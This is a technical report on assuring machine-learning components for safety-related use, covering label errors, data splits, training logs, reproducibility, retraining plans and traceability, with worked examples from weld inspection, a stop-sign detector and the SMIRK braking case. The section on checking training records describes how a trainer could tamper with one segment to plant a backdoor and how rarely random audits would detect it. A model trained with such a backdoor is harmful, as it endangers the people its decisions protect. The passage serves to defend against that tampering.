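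A rate like that would badly distort a small test. The plant's detection standard requires the weld tool to find 29 defects out of 29. If each label has a 3.3% chance of being wrong, there is a 62% chance that at least one of the 29 labeled defects doesn't need repair, and a good model could fail the test for correctly ignoring it.

Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. If one radiographer labels the data and finds 90% of the defects, the other 10% go into the dataset as sound welds. The model learns to classify them as sound, and a test against the same labels counts its misses as correct. Such a test can't show that the tool finds defects that radiographers miss, which is the expected benefit of using it as a second reader. Showing that would require labels from a better source, such as several readers, ultrasonic inspection or cutting the weld open.

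Checking a random sample, as the developers do for DR3, gives useful evidence if the sample is large enough. If 300 random labels contain no errors, the developers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). But the checker has to be more reliable than the original labeller, or they may both make the same mistake. Hawkins also warns that labelling errors become more likely as the team grows and practices vary. A precise label definition, with examples of borderline cases, is probably the easiest way to limit these errors.

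### Three datasets

AMLAS divides the data by purpose. Developers build the model with development data, which includes the examples used to train it and the "validation" examples used to tune it. They compare finished candidates on internal test data. No one runs a model on the verification data until the developers consider it fit for release. The names often cause confusion because safety engineers normally use "validation" to mean checking that a finished product meets its users' needs.

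Choosing the model with the best test score makes that score too optimistic. Suppose developers train 20 models that each find 90% of signs on average, and test them on 100 signs. If the models' errors are independent, there is about a 70% chance that at least one model scores 95% or more by luck. The developers would choose that model, and it would appear to meet a 95% requirement on the internal test, but it would find only about 90% of signs in new data.

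The verification data must therefore be independent of the developers, as well as separate from their files. In Hawkins's example, people who took no part in the development create the verification set. The IET also suggests separate teams, whose degree of independence may depend on how much safety relies on the system. Without independence, testers may miss overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but can't generalise to new ones.

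A random split can leak information even when no image appears twice. Hawkins's developers set aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. If a dataset contains successive video frames, a random 20% will include frames almost identical to those in the development data, and the model can score well by recognising a particular sign on a particular street. Splitting the data by sign or by road is safer. For welds, all images of one weld should go into the same dataset, and ideally so should all images of welds by the same welder.

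Paterson and colleagues say that verification data need not be balanced or complete, and should over-represent realistic cases likely to cause problems. The overall score then no longer estimates performance on the road. If half the verification images were foggy, the detector described earlier, with 97% recall in clear weather and 77% in fog, would score 87%, not the 95% it achieves on the road. Testers can still estimate recall on the road by weighting the recall in each condition by how often that condition occurs there, but only if they know those frequencies and have enough images of each condition.

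Verification data also lose value with use. If a model fails and the testers tell its developers which images it got wrong, the developers will probably fix those cases. A later pass on the same images is then weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt. Testers could report only the type of condition in which the model failed, or hold back a second set of images for the retest.

### When defects are scarce

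Holding back data is difficult when there are few examples, as in ONR's weld application. If 1% of welds have a defect that needs repair, a plant has to inspect about 2,900 welds to collect the 29 defects for one verification test. Running that test separately for five ranges of wall thickness would require about 14,500 welds and leave nothing for training.

Developers can train with fewer examples by using transfer learning. In the version the IET describes, they copy parts of a model trained on a similar task, add new untrained layers and then train the result on labelled data from their own application. A weld tool might start from a model trained on radiographs of castings. The IET cautions that this doesn't work for data from custom sensors, because pre-trained models for such data rarely exist or may be too sensitive to share.

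Developers can also use synthetic data. A simulation can produce as many defects as they want, including rare types, and its labels are correct because the software placed each defect. But the IET points out that generated data can only be as representative as the model that produced them. If a simulation draws every crack as a sharp dark line, a model trained on its images may miss faint cracks.

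In the stop-sign example, the developers use simple mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain, then check random samples of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy. A person can see whether an image looks like rain, but will find it much harder to tell whether the artificial rain hides the same details as real rain, or whether the software leaves a faint pattern that the model could learn to rely on.

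Synthetic data are therefore safer in training than in verification. A test on real images should reveal whether poor synthetic images have spoiled the training. But if the verification images come from the same software as the training images, the model may pass because it has learned features peculiar to that software's images. Hawkins allows altered images in verification where real ones are unavailable, as do Paterson and colleagues, and this may be unavoidable for conditions such as dense fog. In that case it would help to use different software from the developers', report the synthetic results separately and include at least a few real examples. For welds, a plant could also make test pieces with deliberate flaws, although these may differ from natural defects.

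### Whether the data are the specification

Adelard's claim that training data become the real specification has some support from Paterson and colleagues, who describe data requirements as an encoding of the ML safety requirements. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For the tasks that people give to trained models, nobody can write down the right output for every input.
2. The written requirements therefore leave many cases open.
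3. Training adjusts the model until its outputs are close to the labels.
4. In the open cases, the examples and labels therefore decide what the model does.

If this is right, the data do the work that a detailed specification does in ordinary software, and assessors should review them as carefully.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. EASA said in a September 2026 conference paper that it may be difficult to describe the behaviour of such systems fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next. The third step describes how supervised learning works. The conclusion in the last step is too strong, because the data don't fully determine the model's behaviour either. Hawkins's developers train many candidate models for the same task, and each one is different. Paterson and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of training. Two models can give the same output for every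 training example but different outputs for a new image, so the training method also affects what the model does.

The opposing view is that requirements must come first, because hazards exist whether or not the data includes them. A child can run into the road even if no image in the dataset shows it. The IET adds that accidents may begin in abnormal conditions, which are rare in data from normal operation. A specification drawn from the available data would therefore tend to omit the conditions that matter most for safety. Collecting more of the same data doesn't solve this, because a model can fit expected situations too closely and fail on unusual ones.

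Label errors are another reason to put requirements first. Someone can call a label wrong only by comparing it with an intention that exists outside the dataset, so the data cannot be the final authority on correct behaviour.

The two views can be reconciled, because the data largely determine how the model behaves and the requirements determine whether that behaviour is acceptable. Labellers will meet cases that the requirements don't cover, such as a stop sign printed on the back of a lorry. Because their labels affect how the model behaves, they should refer these cases to the safety engineers, who can decide what the car should do and add the cases to the data definition.

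### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO/PAS 8800 gives the most direct method for linking data to hazards. Hawkins explains that developers who follow it must define a dataset life cycle that runs from gathering and creating the data through safety analysis, verification and validation to management and maintenance. In the safety analysis, they look for "insufficiencies" in the dataset, what causes them and whether they could violate a safety requirement. The dataset requirements must then specify how to prevent or mitigate each insufficiency, and developers must be able to trace them to the AI safety requirements. The life cycle must also allow for changes in those requirements and for problems that appear in operation.

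For the weld tool, an insufficiency might be that only 3 of 100 defects are in thick walls. The root cause could be that another site inspects most of the thick pipes, and the possible consequence is that the tool misses defects in them. The plant could obtain films from the other site or exclude thick pipes from the operating domain.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers data for high-risk systems. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must also document details such as where the data came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, what they assume it measures, and any gaps. Article 10 is broader than ISO/PAS 8800 because it also deals with discrimination, though this has little bearing on welds. The July 2026 amendments widened the legal basis for processing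 personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

EASA's 2024 concept paper asks aviation developers to set "data quality requirements". These cover the data's relevance, origin, format, accuracy and resolution, the annotation process, traceability, protection against corruption, completeness and representativeness, and the independence of the datasets. This list comes closest to combining a data definition with data requirements. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 10, so aviation companies may meet many of the same demands through aviation rules.

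The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that reads medical images, a task much like the weld tool's. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers describe how they collected their data, how they established the correct answers, how well the data represent the intended patients, and how they kept test data independent. The recommendation on correct answers is especially useful because following it means explaining who the expert readers were and what happened when they disagreed. FDA (2025) states that the draft is not final and not for implementation.

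| Document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which has a lower standing than a full ISO standard |
| Article 10 | In law, but it doesn't apply until December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EASA's data quality requirements | Proposed, not binding |
| FDA's lifecycle guidance | Draft |

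The FDA has made finishing its guidance one of its top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, as Taylor (2026) reported in October in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The agency has already finalised a narrower document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), under which a manufacturer can seek advance approval for specified changes to a device and for how it will manage the retraining data. In Europe, lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly so that companies would first have the necessary standards, which are still being developed, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

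None of these documents sets a minimum number of images or a maximum rate of label errors. A single figure would not suit every application, because a plant that uses the weld tool as a second reader can tolerate more errors than one that accepts films no radiographer has read. Developers therefore have to derive their own limits from the safety requirements. An assessor who finds "at least 50 defects in walls over 12 mm" in a data requirement should ask how the developer chose 50. With 50 such defects in the verification set, the plant could show a 90% detection rate at 95% confidence even if the tool missed one, but not if the same 50 also had to be used for training.

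## Training approach and training records

The training approach, the last item on the 2023 list, covers the choice of model type, starting point and rule for when to stop training. These choices can lead two teams to different models even if they train on the same images. In practice, developers write the training approach before they train, to set out what they intend to do, and keep a separate training record as they go, of what they did and why. An assessor needs both documents, because developers may not follow their plan, and without a plan they can present any choice afterwards as deliberate.

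### Fixing the approach

For the stop-sign detector, the approach might be:

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Learning method | Supervised learning on labelled images |
| Model family | YOLO, a widely used type of object detector |
| Starting weights (the model's parameters before training) | Copied from an existing model |
| Objective | A loss that penalises missed signs, false signs and misplaced boxes |
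| Stopping rule | Stop when the loss on the validation images has not improved for ten passes through the data |
| Selection rule | Of the candidates that meet SR1, SR2 and SR3 in all weather conditions, choose the one with the fewest misses |

Developers can't fix every setting in advance because they rarely know which will work best. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise for scientific work, in which a scientist fixes the data and the required performance at the start, experiments freely, and then posts a complete plan for each candidate before the formal training run. The experiments go unrecorded, but a safety case needs at least a summary of them, because the best of many test scores is partly due to luck.

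The selection rule is especially worth fixing early. Paterson and colleagues expect several candidates to meet both SR1 and SR2, and suggest choosing one that is "Pareto optimal", meaning that no other candidate is better on one measure without being worse on the other. Suppose candidate A misses the sign in 2% of frames and reports a false sign in 0.9%, while the figures are 3% and 0.5% for B, and 4% and 0.6% for C. B is better than C on both measures, which rules out C. But A and B are both Pareto optimal, so the developers still have to decide whether fewer misses are worth more false detections. They should base that decision on the hazard analysis, and it is easier to trust if they made it before they knew which candidate it would favour.

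Stopping rules also need exact wording. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) includes a sample log entry in which developers stop training when the loss has barely changed for ten iterations, to avoid overfitting. The entry doesn't specify which data they use to measure the loss. Training loss may level off long after the model has started to overfit, so the rule should refer to validation loss. It should also define how small a change counts as "barely".

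### What the record holds

A useful record allows an assessor to check specific things:

| Item | What an assessor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Data version and processing steps | Whether the developers trained on the data that met the data requirements |
| Code and library versions | Whether a known software fault could affect the model |
| Settings, such as the learning rate | Whether the run followed the approach |
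| Random seeds | Whether the developers could repeat the run |
| Hardware | Whether a repeat on another machine should match |
| Rejected candidates | How many attempts it took to get the chosen model |
| Results for every candidate | Whether the developers applied their selection rule |
| Reason for each choice | Whether anyone considered the effect on safety |

AMLAS divides this material between two logs. In the data generation log, developers explain how they collected, processed and augmented the data. If they used a simulator, for example, they record its configuration so that they can generate the same data again. In a medical example from Hawkins and colleagues, many patient records lack a blood pressure reading. The developers find that blood pressure is correlated with age, so they estimate the missing values from age and record this reason in the log. An assessor could object that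 a patient with dangerously high blood pressure would get a value typical of their age, which hides the cases that matter. Without the log, the assessor might not know that some readings were estimates.

The model development log covers the choice of model, settings, training techniques and software tools. When a model fails a test, developers can't fix it by correcting a line of code, but the log's record of earlier attempts may help them decide what to try next.

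In the safety argument, the data generation log gives context for the claim that the data meet their requirements, but the evidence for that claim is a separate set of validation results. The model development log is itself the evidence that the type of model, its parameters and the development process are each appropriate. The test results are the evidence that the selected model meets its safety requirements on the internal test data.

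The AMLAS template therefore supports those three claims only with the developers' own explanations. Developers can believe a bad reason, so the log is much stronger evidence if it includes measurements, such as a comparison with the option they rejected.

### A sample entry and its faults

Paterson and colleagues start their stop-sign detector from the weights of a model that an autonomous truck used to perceive its surroundings. They argue that driving scenes look similar from both vehicles, so the truck's weights should be close to the ones the car needs. Written up as a log entry, with invented details, this might read:

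- **Decision:** Start from the truck detector, version 2.3. Replace its final layers, then train the whole network on version 1.4 of the development data.
- **Alternatives:** Random weights, or public weights from a model trained on everyday photographs.
- **Reason:** The truck and the car encounter similar scenes. Training should be faster without compromising the safety requirements.
- **Result:** Training took 9 hours, compared with 31 from random weights. Mean average precision on the validation images was 0.92.
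- **Known issues:** None.

The entry supports the claim about speed but not the one about safety. A model can have a mean average precision of 0.92 and still detect poorly at 80 metres, and the entry includes no score for either alternative. The developers could train several models from each starting point and compare their recall in each distance band and weather condition. They would need several because runs from the same starting point can also differ.

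The entry also depends on the truck's view being similar enough to the car's. If the truck's camera is 2.8 metres above the road and the car's is 1.3 metres, a sign 2.1 metres up and 10 metres away is about 4 degrees below the truck's camera but 5 degrees above the car's. At 80 metres both angles are less than 1 degree, so the difference probably matters little for early detection.

The truck's training data are a more serious concern. If the truck kept to motorways, its labellers may have ignored stop signs, and the model may have learned to treat them as background. Further training would probably correct this in clear weather, but perhaps not in dense fog, where the developers have few examples. The truck's images never had to meet the car's data requirements. They might also include streets that appear in the car's verification images, which would make the final test too easy. ONR and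 the Environment Agency presume that the old data are inadequate for this kind of transfer. The car's developers retrain the model, which helps, but "Known issues: None" suggests that nobody asked what the truck's data contained.

These criticisms don't make the truck's weights a bad choice. If independent tests show that the detector meets SR1, SR2 and SR3 in every condition, the origin of its weights matters much less. It matters most in the conditions with the fewest test images, so an assessor should concentrate on those.

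Paterson and colleagues add two common techniques to improve the model: mixing pairs of training images and changing the learning rate during training. They say developers who use a new combination of techniques must show that each still works as expected. The log therefore needs another comparison, because a technique that improves the average score could make the boxes less accurate and put SR3 at risk.

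### Why a repeated run gives different weights

If an assessor asks the developers to reproduce the model by repeating the training, they may be unable to, even with the same data, code and settings. Some of the variation is deliberate, because training software shuffles the images and often chooses the initial weights at random. Developers can usually repeat these steps by recording and reusing the seed, the number from which the software generates its random sequence, but different types of processor may generate different sequences from the same seed.

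Rounding is harder to control. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the answer. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts, and different hardware combines the parts in different orders. Each training step begins with the weights from the previous one, so small differences can grow. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites research in which changing a single bit in the initial parameters led to very different final models.

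*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, getting the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, getting exactly the same result on different hardware. Determinism is often achievable. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), developers who use the PyTorch library can make training repeatable on one platform and software release, but generally have no guarantee across different processors or versions. The same paper cites the US Software Engineering Institute's view that people often overstate the problem. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, as deterministic from end to end. A developer who takes enough care could therefore repeat a run next month, but a nuclear plant may operate for decades, and the original processors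 are unlikely to last that long.

A safety case doesn't depend on repeating the training run, because testers verify one particular set of weights. The plant has to keep that file and show that it is the one in use. A hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, makes this easy to show because any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. If the plant loses the weights, retraining will probably produce a different model, which needs its own verification however good the training records are.

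The record can also show whether the training method works reliably. If the developers train ten models that differ only in their random seeds and all ten meet the requirements, a replacement trained the same way would probably meet them too. If only one does, it may have passed the internal test by luck, and the safety case has to rely more on the independent verification.

### Checking that training happened as recorded

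A well-organized training record can still be false. For example, a developer might skip some of the training that the record describes, or add images that it doesn't mention. Researchers have proposed several ways for an outsider to check whether a record is accurate.

The method of Nguyen and colleagues relies on short stretches of training being nearly repeatable, even though a whole run isn't. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and commits to them by publishing hashes. A verifier then picks random segments, repeats them from the saved weights and checks that the results match. The verifier also trains a separate model to learn what normal training statistics look like.

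Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, use a program that signs a record of every update to the model and replays a random sample of updates during training. In their tests, replaying 1% of updates was enough to detect added, removed or substituted data with near certainty when the amount of data affected was what earlier research found necessary to corrupt a model. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a language model with a fixed order for every calculation, so anyone can replay any step on ordinary hardware and should get exactly the same result.

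The most rigorous option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without revealing the private data or model, that someone carried out a computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) found in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that these proofs are quick to check but very slow to produce.

| Method | Largest model | Reported cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating random segments (Nguyen and colleagues) | 0.5 million parameters | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of one training run | Often misses small fabrications |
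| Signed updates with random replays (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Assumes that the trainer can't forge the signing program |
| Exact replay (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.6 billion | About 5 times slower than optimised software | Checking a whole run takes many auditors |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning (Xia and colleagues) | 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes per step, about 1,000 times the step itself | 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks |

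Random checks catch large deceptions much more easily than small ones. If a trainer fabricates a share *s* of the run and the verifier checks *k* random segments, the fabrication escapes with a probability of at most about

P(escape) = (1 − *s*)ᵏ

With ten checks, a run that is 10% fabricated goes undetected about 35% of the time. In the experiments, 31% to 47% of such runs went undetected, compared with 2% to 4% of runs that were 30% fabricated. Reducing the rate to below 5% for runs that are 10% fabricated takes 29 checks, by the same calculation as for the plant's test on 29 defects. The formula also holds only if the trainer can't predict which segments the verifier will choose.

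A trainer who tampers with a single segment is much harder to catch. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that ten checks would find the tampered segment 1.5% to 12% of the time. One segment might be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. For instance, an attacker could train the detector to ignore any stop sign with a certain sticker. Exact replay would expose such an undeclared change if someone checked the right step.

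None of these methods can show that the declared data or training plan was good. If a labeller marks a cracked weld as sound and the developers declare that image, the training still passes every check. Nguyen and colleagues don't verify how the scientist arrived at the plan, and Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't remove a model's biases. For a plant that trains its own weld tool, honest mistakes are probably a greater risk than fabrication, and good data checks and independent tests protect against them better than provenance checks do. Provenance checks would be more useful when an outside supplier does the training.

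### Locked and continuously learning models

A training record describes how developers produced one set of weights, but some models' weights keep changing during use. Participants in the 2023 sandbox recommended locking AI algorithms and controlling any modifications. ONR and the Environment Agency report that participants thought deep, continuously learning systems could serve as a non-safety aid but were unlikely to be justifiable in safety-related operation. Such systems might also conflict with current guidance on two nuclear licence conditions, one on modifications to existing plant and the other on operating instructions.

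The main argument for locking the weights is that test results apply only to the weights tested. If the weld tool updates itself every night, the plant uses an unverified model the next day. Even a small amount of new data can make a model worse, for example if the new images have a different noise level.

Continuous learning can also reinforce the tool's mistakes. Suppose the weld tool learns from the final decisions of radiographers who have come to rely on it, and the tool and the radiographers miss the same 5 of every 100 defects. Those 5 enter the training data labelled as sound welds, and the tool becomes more confident in the mistakes it shares with the radiographers. Its measured agreement with them could rise while its true detection rate fell.

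A locked model can't adapt as equipment ages or new types of defect appear. To deal with this, a plant can retrain the model from time to time and verify each new version before use. This lets the plant use new data, but it has to justify every release.

### Retraining approved in advance

The FDA's predetermined change control plans can reduce that burden. A manufacturer submits the plan for approval with its original marketing application. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the main contents: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new marketing application, although some modifications still require one.

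A nuclear operator could borrow this structure. For the weld tool, a plan might contain:

- **Planned change:** Retrain once a year on new films of the same types of weld from the same X-ray machine.
- **Method:** Keep the model family, settings and selection rule. Test the new version on at least 29 defects that neither the model nor its developers have seen, and keep the old version if the new one fails.
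- **Impact assessment:** Run both versions on the same films and examine every defect that the old version found and the new one missed.
- **Changes outside the plan:** A different X-ray machine, a new type of defect or any increase in the tool's authority.

Comparing individual films matters because a better average can hide new failures. If the old version finds 90 of 100 defects and the new one finds 92, the new version may have found six additional defects but missed four that the old one found. Those four could all be cracks in thick pipes.

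Repeated retraining also gives a poor model more chances to pass. A version that finds 90% of defects on average has a 4.7% chance of finding all 29 in a test. If the developers produce ten such versions and test each on fresh defects, the chance that at least one passes is about 38%, assuming independent results. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, and the developers should record the failed ones. Defects are scarce, so the plant may not find 29 new ones every year.

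This route resembles the sandbox advice in that the plant still uses a locked model between releases and someone still verifies each version. But the regulator reviews the method of change once, instead of reviewing every change. That is reasonable when the changes are narrow and the tests are strong, but a vague plan such as "retrain to improve performance" would give the developers almost unlimited discretion.

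The American approach is also fairly new. Ropes & Gray (2024) date the first final version of the guidance to December 2024, and FDA issued the current version in August 2025. Knobbe Martens note that FDA guidance doesn't create legally enforceable responsibilities. The agency is still working out its approach to generative AI in medical devices, and FDA (2026) asked for comments in August on topics including monitoring such devices once they are on the market.

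### How much to log

Developers can fairly object that full logging takes a lot of computing time, storage and staff time, and that hardly anyone will read the result. Donaghy and colleagues calculated a hash of the model's state at every step, which reduced their training speed by about 22%. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that keeping every saved checkpoint would take 3.8 gigabytes for a model of only 500,000 parameters. Staff need time to write explanations, and readers of a long log can miss the one doubtful decision among hundreds of routine ones.

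The objection is a strong argument against logging everything in the same detail, but a much weaker one against keeping any record. Software can easily save the data version, code version, settings, seed, hardware and results for every run. Nobody has to read these files routinely, but they become useful when a model fails in use and engineers need to find out why. By then it is usually too late to reconstruct which candidates the developers rejected or which images they removed.

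People then need to write explanations only for choices that could affect a safety requirement, such as the truck weights, the confidence threshold and the removal of any images. They don't need to explain a folder name or a small change to the learning rate that made no difference to the results. Developers could begin the log with a one-page list of the important decisions, so that an assessor knows where to look.

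The level of detail can also depend on the consequences of failure. Hawkins and colleagues apply this principle to verification, where they say the testers' independence should be proportionate to the model's criticality. The sandbox participants likewise favoured a graded approach to machine learning, based on the safety significance of the structure concerned. For a weld tool that acts as a second reader, automatic records and explanations of a few decisions might be enough. If the tool is the only reader of most cleared films, its developers should also explain why they rejected the closest alternatives, repeat the training with several seeds, and have someone outside the team check that the log matches the saved files.

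## How the statements are recorded and linked together

The statements of use, requirements, operating domain, data and training are usually in separate documents that different people write and revise at different times. A safety case needs traceability between them, meaning that a reader can follow links from a hazard to a requirement, a dataset, a training run, a model version and a test result, and back again.

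### Identifiers, versions and links

Each item needs an identifier that never changes and a version number that changes whenever someone edits it. Each link should give the identifier and version at both ends. For the weld-reading tool, an invented entry might be:

- **Requirement:** WR-3, version 2. The tool finds at least 90% of the defects that need repair, at 95% confidence.
- **Derived from:** hazard H-1, version 1 (a missed defect leads to a leak).
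- **Applies in:** operating domain OD-1, version 1.3.
- **Tested on:** verification data VD-1, version 2.0.
- **Component:** weights W-1, version 4, with a confidence threshold of 0.35.
- **Evidence:** test report T-12, version 1. The tool found 29 of 29 defects.
- **Supports:** claim C-5 in the safety case, version 6.

Without the version of the verification data, nobody could tell whether the test was run before or after the labels were corrected. Following the links forward from the hazards shows which requirements are untested, and following them backward shows which tests and datasets serve no requirement.

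Goal Structuring Notation has two types of link. "Supported by" connects a claim to smaller claims or evidence, and "in context of" connects it to the conditions under which it holds. A test report is evidence. The operating domain is normally context, because citing the domain table as evidence would show only that the team wrote the table.

### One requirement through a published case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for an AI component, published along with its code and data. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that works only in a driving simulator. The team followed AMLAS, which calls for 34 documents and other items, each with its own letter code.

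SMIRK uses radar to detect objects in the car's path. If the car will hit one in less than 4 seconds, a YOLO detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, the car brakes unless a "safety cage" finds that the image is too different from the training data. The safety cage uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs an image, because its reconstructions of unfamiliar images are usually poor.

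The chain of statements runs as follows:

- **Operating domain:** a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.
- **System requirement:** SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
- **Hazards:** SMIRK misses a pedestrian, or it brakes for something else ("ghost braking"). A driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but can't counteract ghost braking.
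- **ML requirements:** the component identifies pedestrians whenever the radar gives less than 4 seconds to a collision, and rejects false detections that don't resemble the training data.
- **Data:** 4,928 simulated scenes with pedestrians and 100 with shapes such as cones, split into development, internal test and verification data. Each of the eight pedestrian figures appears in only one of the three.
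- **Training:** ten passes through the data, starting without pre-trained weights. The developers set the confidence threshold at 0.448, which gave a false detection in 0.1% of the validation images.

The team turned the ML requirements into six performance requirements. Four of them, with the results on the verification data, are:

| Written requirement | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|
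| Identifies pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Makes at most 0.1 false detections per 100 images within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Misses a pedestrian in more than one of five successive frames in at most 1% of sequences | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The other two limit the position error to 50 cm and require at least 10 images per second. The largest error was 12.8 cm, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds, a rate of about 19 images per second.

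In the simulator, SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, and it never braked for a shape. The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios that began with the person 15 or 20 metres away. These collisions don't violate the system requirement, which covers when SMIRK starts to brake but not whether the car stops in time.

The top-level claim in the safety case is that the component satisfies its safety requirements within the operating domain. The system description, the domain and the requirements are the context for this claim, which assumes that the requirements are correct. Below it, the verification results support the claim that the model meets the ML requirements. The verification log supports a separate claim that the testing was independent, because engineers who took no part in developing the model led the tests.

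### A limit that changed on the way to the test

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all of its requirements, but the last row of the table shows a failure. The written requirement allows 1% of sequences to contain repeated misses, and the result with the safety cage is 2.3%. The test report lists this as a pass because it uses a limit of 3%. The paper gives no reason for the higher limit, which could be a deliberate relaxation or a copying error.

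On the verification data, the detector alone meets the 1% limit but makes too many false detections, so neither version meets every requirement as written. The version with the safety cage met them all on the internal test data, where only 0.24% of sequences had repeated misses, so the problem appeared only in the independent test. With a correct link to the 1% limit, the team would have gone back to an earlier stage.

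In the published totals, the safety cage removed 307 false detections within 80 metres but added 2,762 misses, all of them within 50 metres. Once the cage rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it in every later frame, so a single wrong rejection can prevent braking. No such failure occurred in the simulator tests, but only 50 of them included pedestrians, and 25 of those used slightly altered values. If each of the 50 had a 2.3% chance of revealing the problem, all of them would still pass about 31% of the time.

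With the cage, children account for 249 of the 2,927 misses within 50 metres. The rest involve the other two figures in the verification data, a woman in business clothes and a road worker. None of the three appeared in the development data, from which the autoencoder learned what a normal image looks like, so it may have treated their clothing as abnormal.

One data requirement calls for images of every type of pedestrian in the operating domain. The full dataset meets it, but the development data contains only three of the eight pedestrian figures. Linking the requirement to the development data, rather than to "the data", would have exposed this gap. The team's traceability table also marks the requirement on repeated misses as unrelated to any data requirement, so an engineer who followed the links from the failed test would not reach the probable cause.

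### Other weak links in SMIRK

The traceability table covers 19 of the 20 data requirements. The missing one calls for both positive and negative examples and is particularly relevant to ghost braking. A script could find such an omission by comparing the two lists of identifiers.

Some statements are linked to a reason, but the reason is weak. The 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and Borg and colleagues say they validated it through a feasibility study and system tests. The study and tests show that SMIRK can reach 93%, but not that 93% is safe enough.

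The 80-metre limit has a better basis, because a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in 4 seconds. But if a pedestrian runs towards the car at nearly 15 km/h, the radar reaches its 4-second limit at about 94 metres, where the performance requirements don't apply. This gap may not matter, since about 3.4 seconds remain when the pedestrian is 80 metres away, but the record should explain why it is acceptable.

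### What the SMIRK team learned

Borg and colleagues found that even this very limited operating domain produced a large safety case. They also found that a simulator gives poor negative examples, because nothing appears in a scene unless someone adds it, whereas real roads contain litter, animals and signs that nobody planned.

The term "false positive" confused people on the project. A detection counts as false if its box overlaps the true box too little, even when it contains a real pedestrian. The safety cage rejected every basic shape, so the 23 false detections that remained within 80 metres all contained real pedestrians, and braking would have been correct if the pedestrian was in the car's path. The team therefore used "false positive" only for the model's errors and "ghost braking" for the car's. Otherwise, a reader could mistake the false-detection figure for a measure of the hazard.

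The team also had to agree on how to compare candidate models. YOLO's default score gives 90% of the weight to the mean of average precision over increasingly strict box-overlap thresholds. The team instead used average precision at a single overlap threshold of 0.5, because it is easier to interpret. A safety case should record this choice, since a different score could select a different model.

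Companies on the project were reluctant to be named on anything that might imply liability. To keep the project going, the team removed most of the information about who had contributed what. Readers can see what changed in the files, but often not which organisation was responsible, and the team accepts that this weakens its work. A real operator couldn't do the same, because someone has to be accountable for each decision.

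### The traffic-sign example

BSI's traffic-sign example, by Hawkins, follows ISO/PAS 8800, which calls the required documents and other outputs "work products". The four phases in the example have 13 of them, and most have a counterpart in SMIRK:

| Phase | Work products in ISO/PAS 8800 | Nearest items in SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Definition of the input space, AI safety requirements, known insufficiencies | Operating domain, ML requirements, log of erroneous behaviour |
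| Design | Architecture, development process, implemented component | System and component descriptions, model development log, model |
| Data | Dataset life cycle, evidence from its phases, safety analyses, dataset requirements | Data requirements, data generation log, data test results |
| Verification and validation | Verification report, integrated system, validation report | Verification results, integrated system, simulator test results |

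The input space definition combines two statements that this report has treated separately. Its "semantic" part covers the conditions on the road, and its "syntactic" part covers the form of the data, such as image size and resolution.

AMLAS has no separate equivalent of the dataset safety analysis, which looks for gaps in the data. For SMIRK, that analysis might have drawn attention to the three figures in the development data.

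ISO/PAS 8800 also has stricter rules about what a requirement can link to. Each refined requirement must trace to a requirement from the wider system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of poor performance. If the AI system doesn't fully meet a requirement, or meets it only for some inputs, its developers must report this to the team responsible for the wider system. SMIRK's log of erroneous behaviour, which has a similar purpose, lists weak detection of partly visible pedestrians. The version with the safety cage detected only 76% of them in the internal test.

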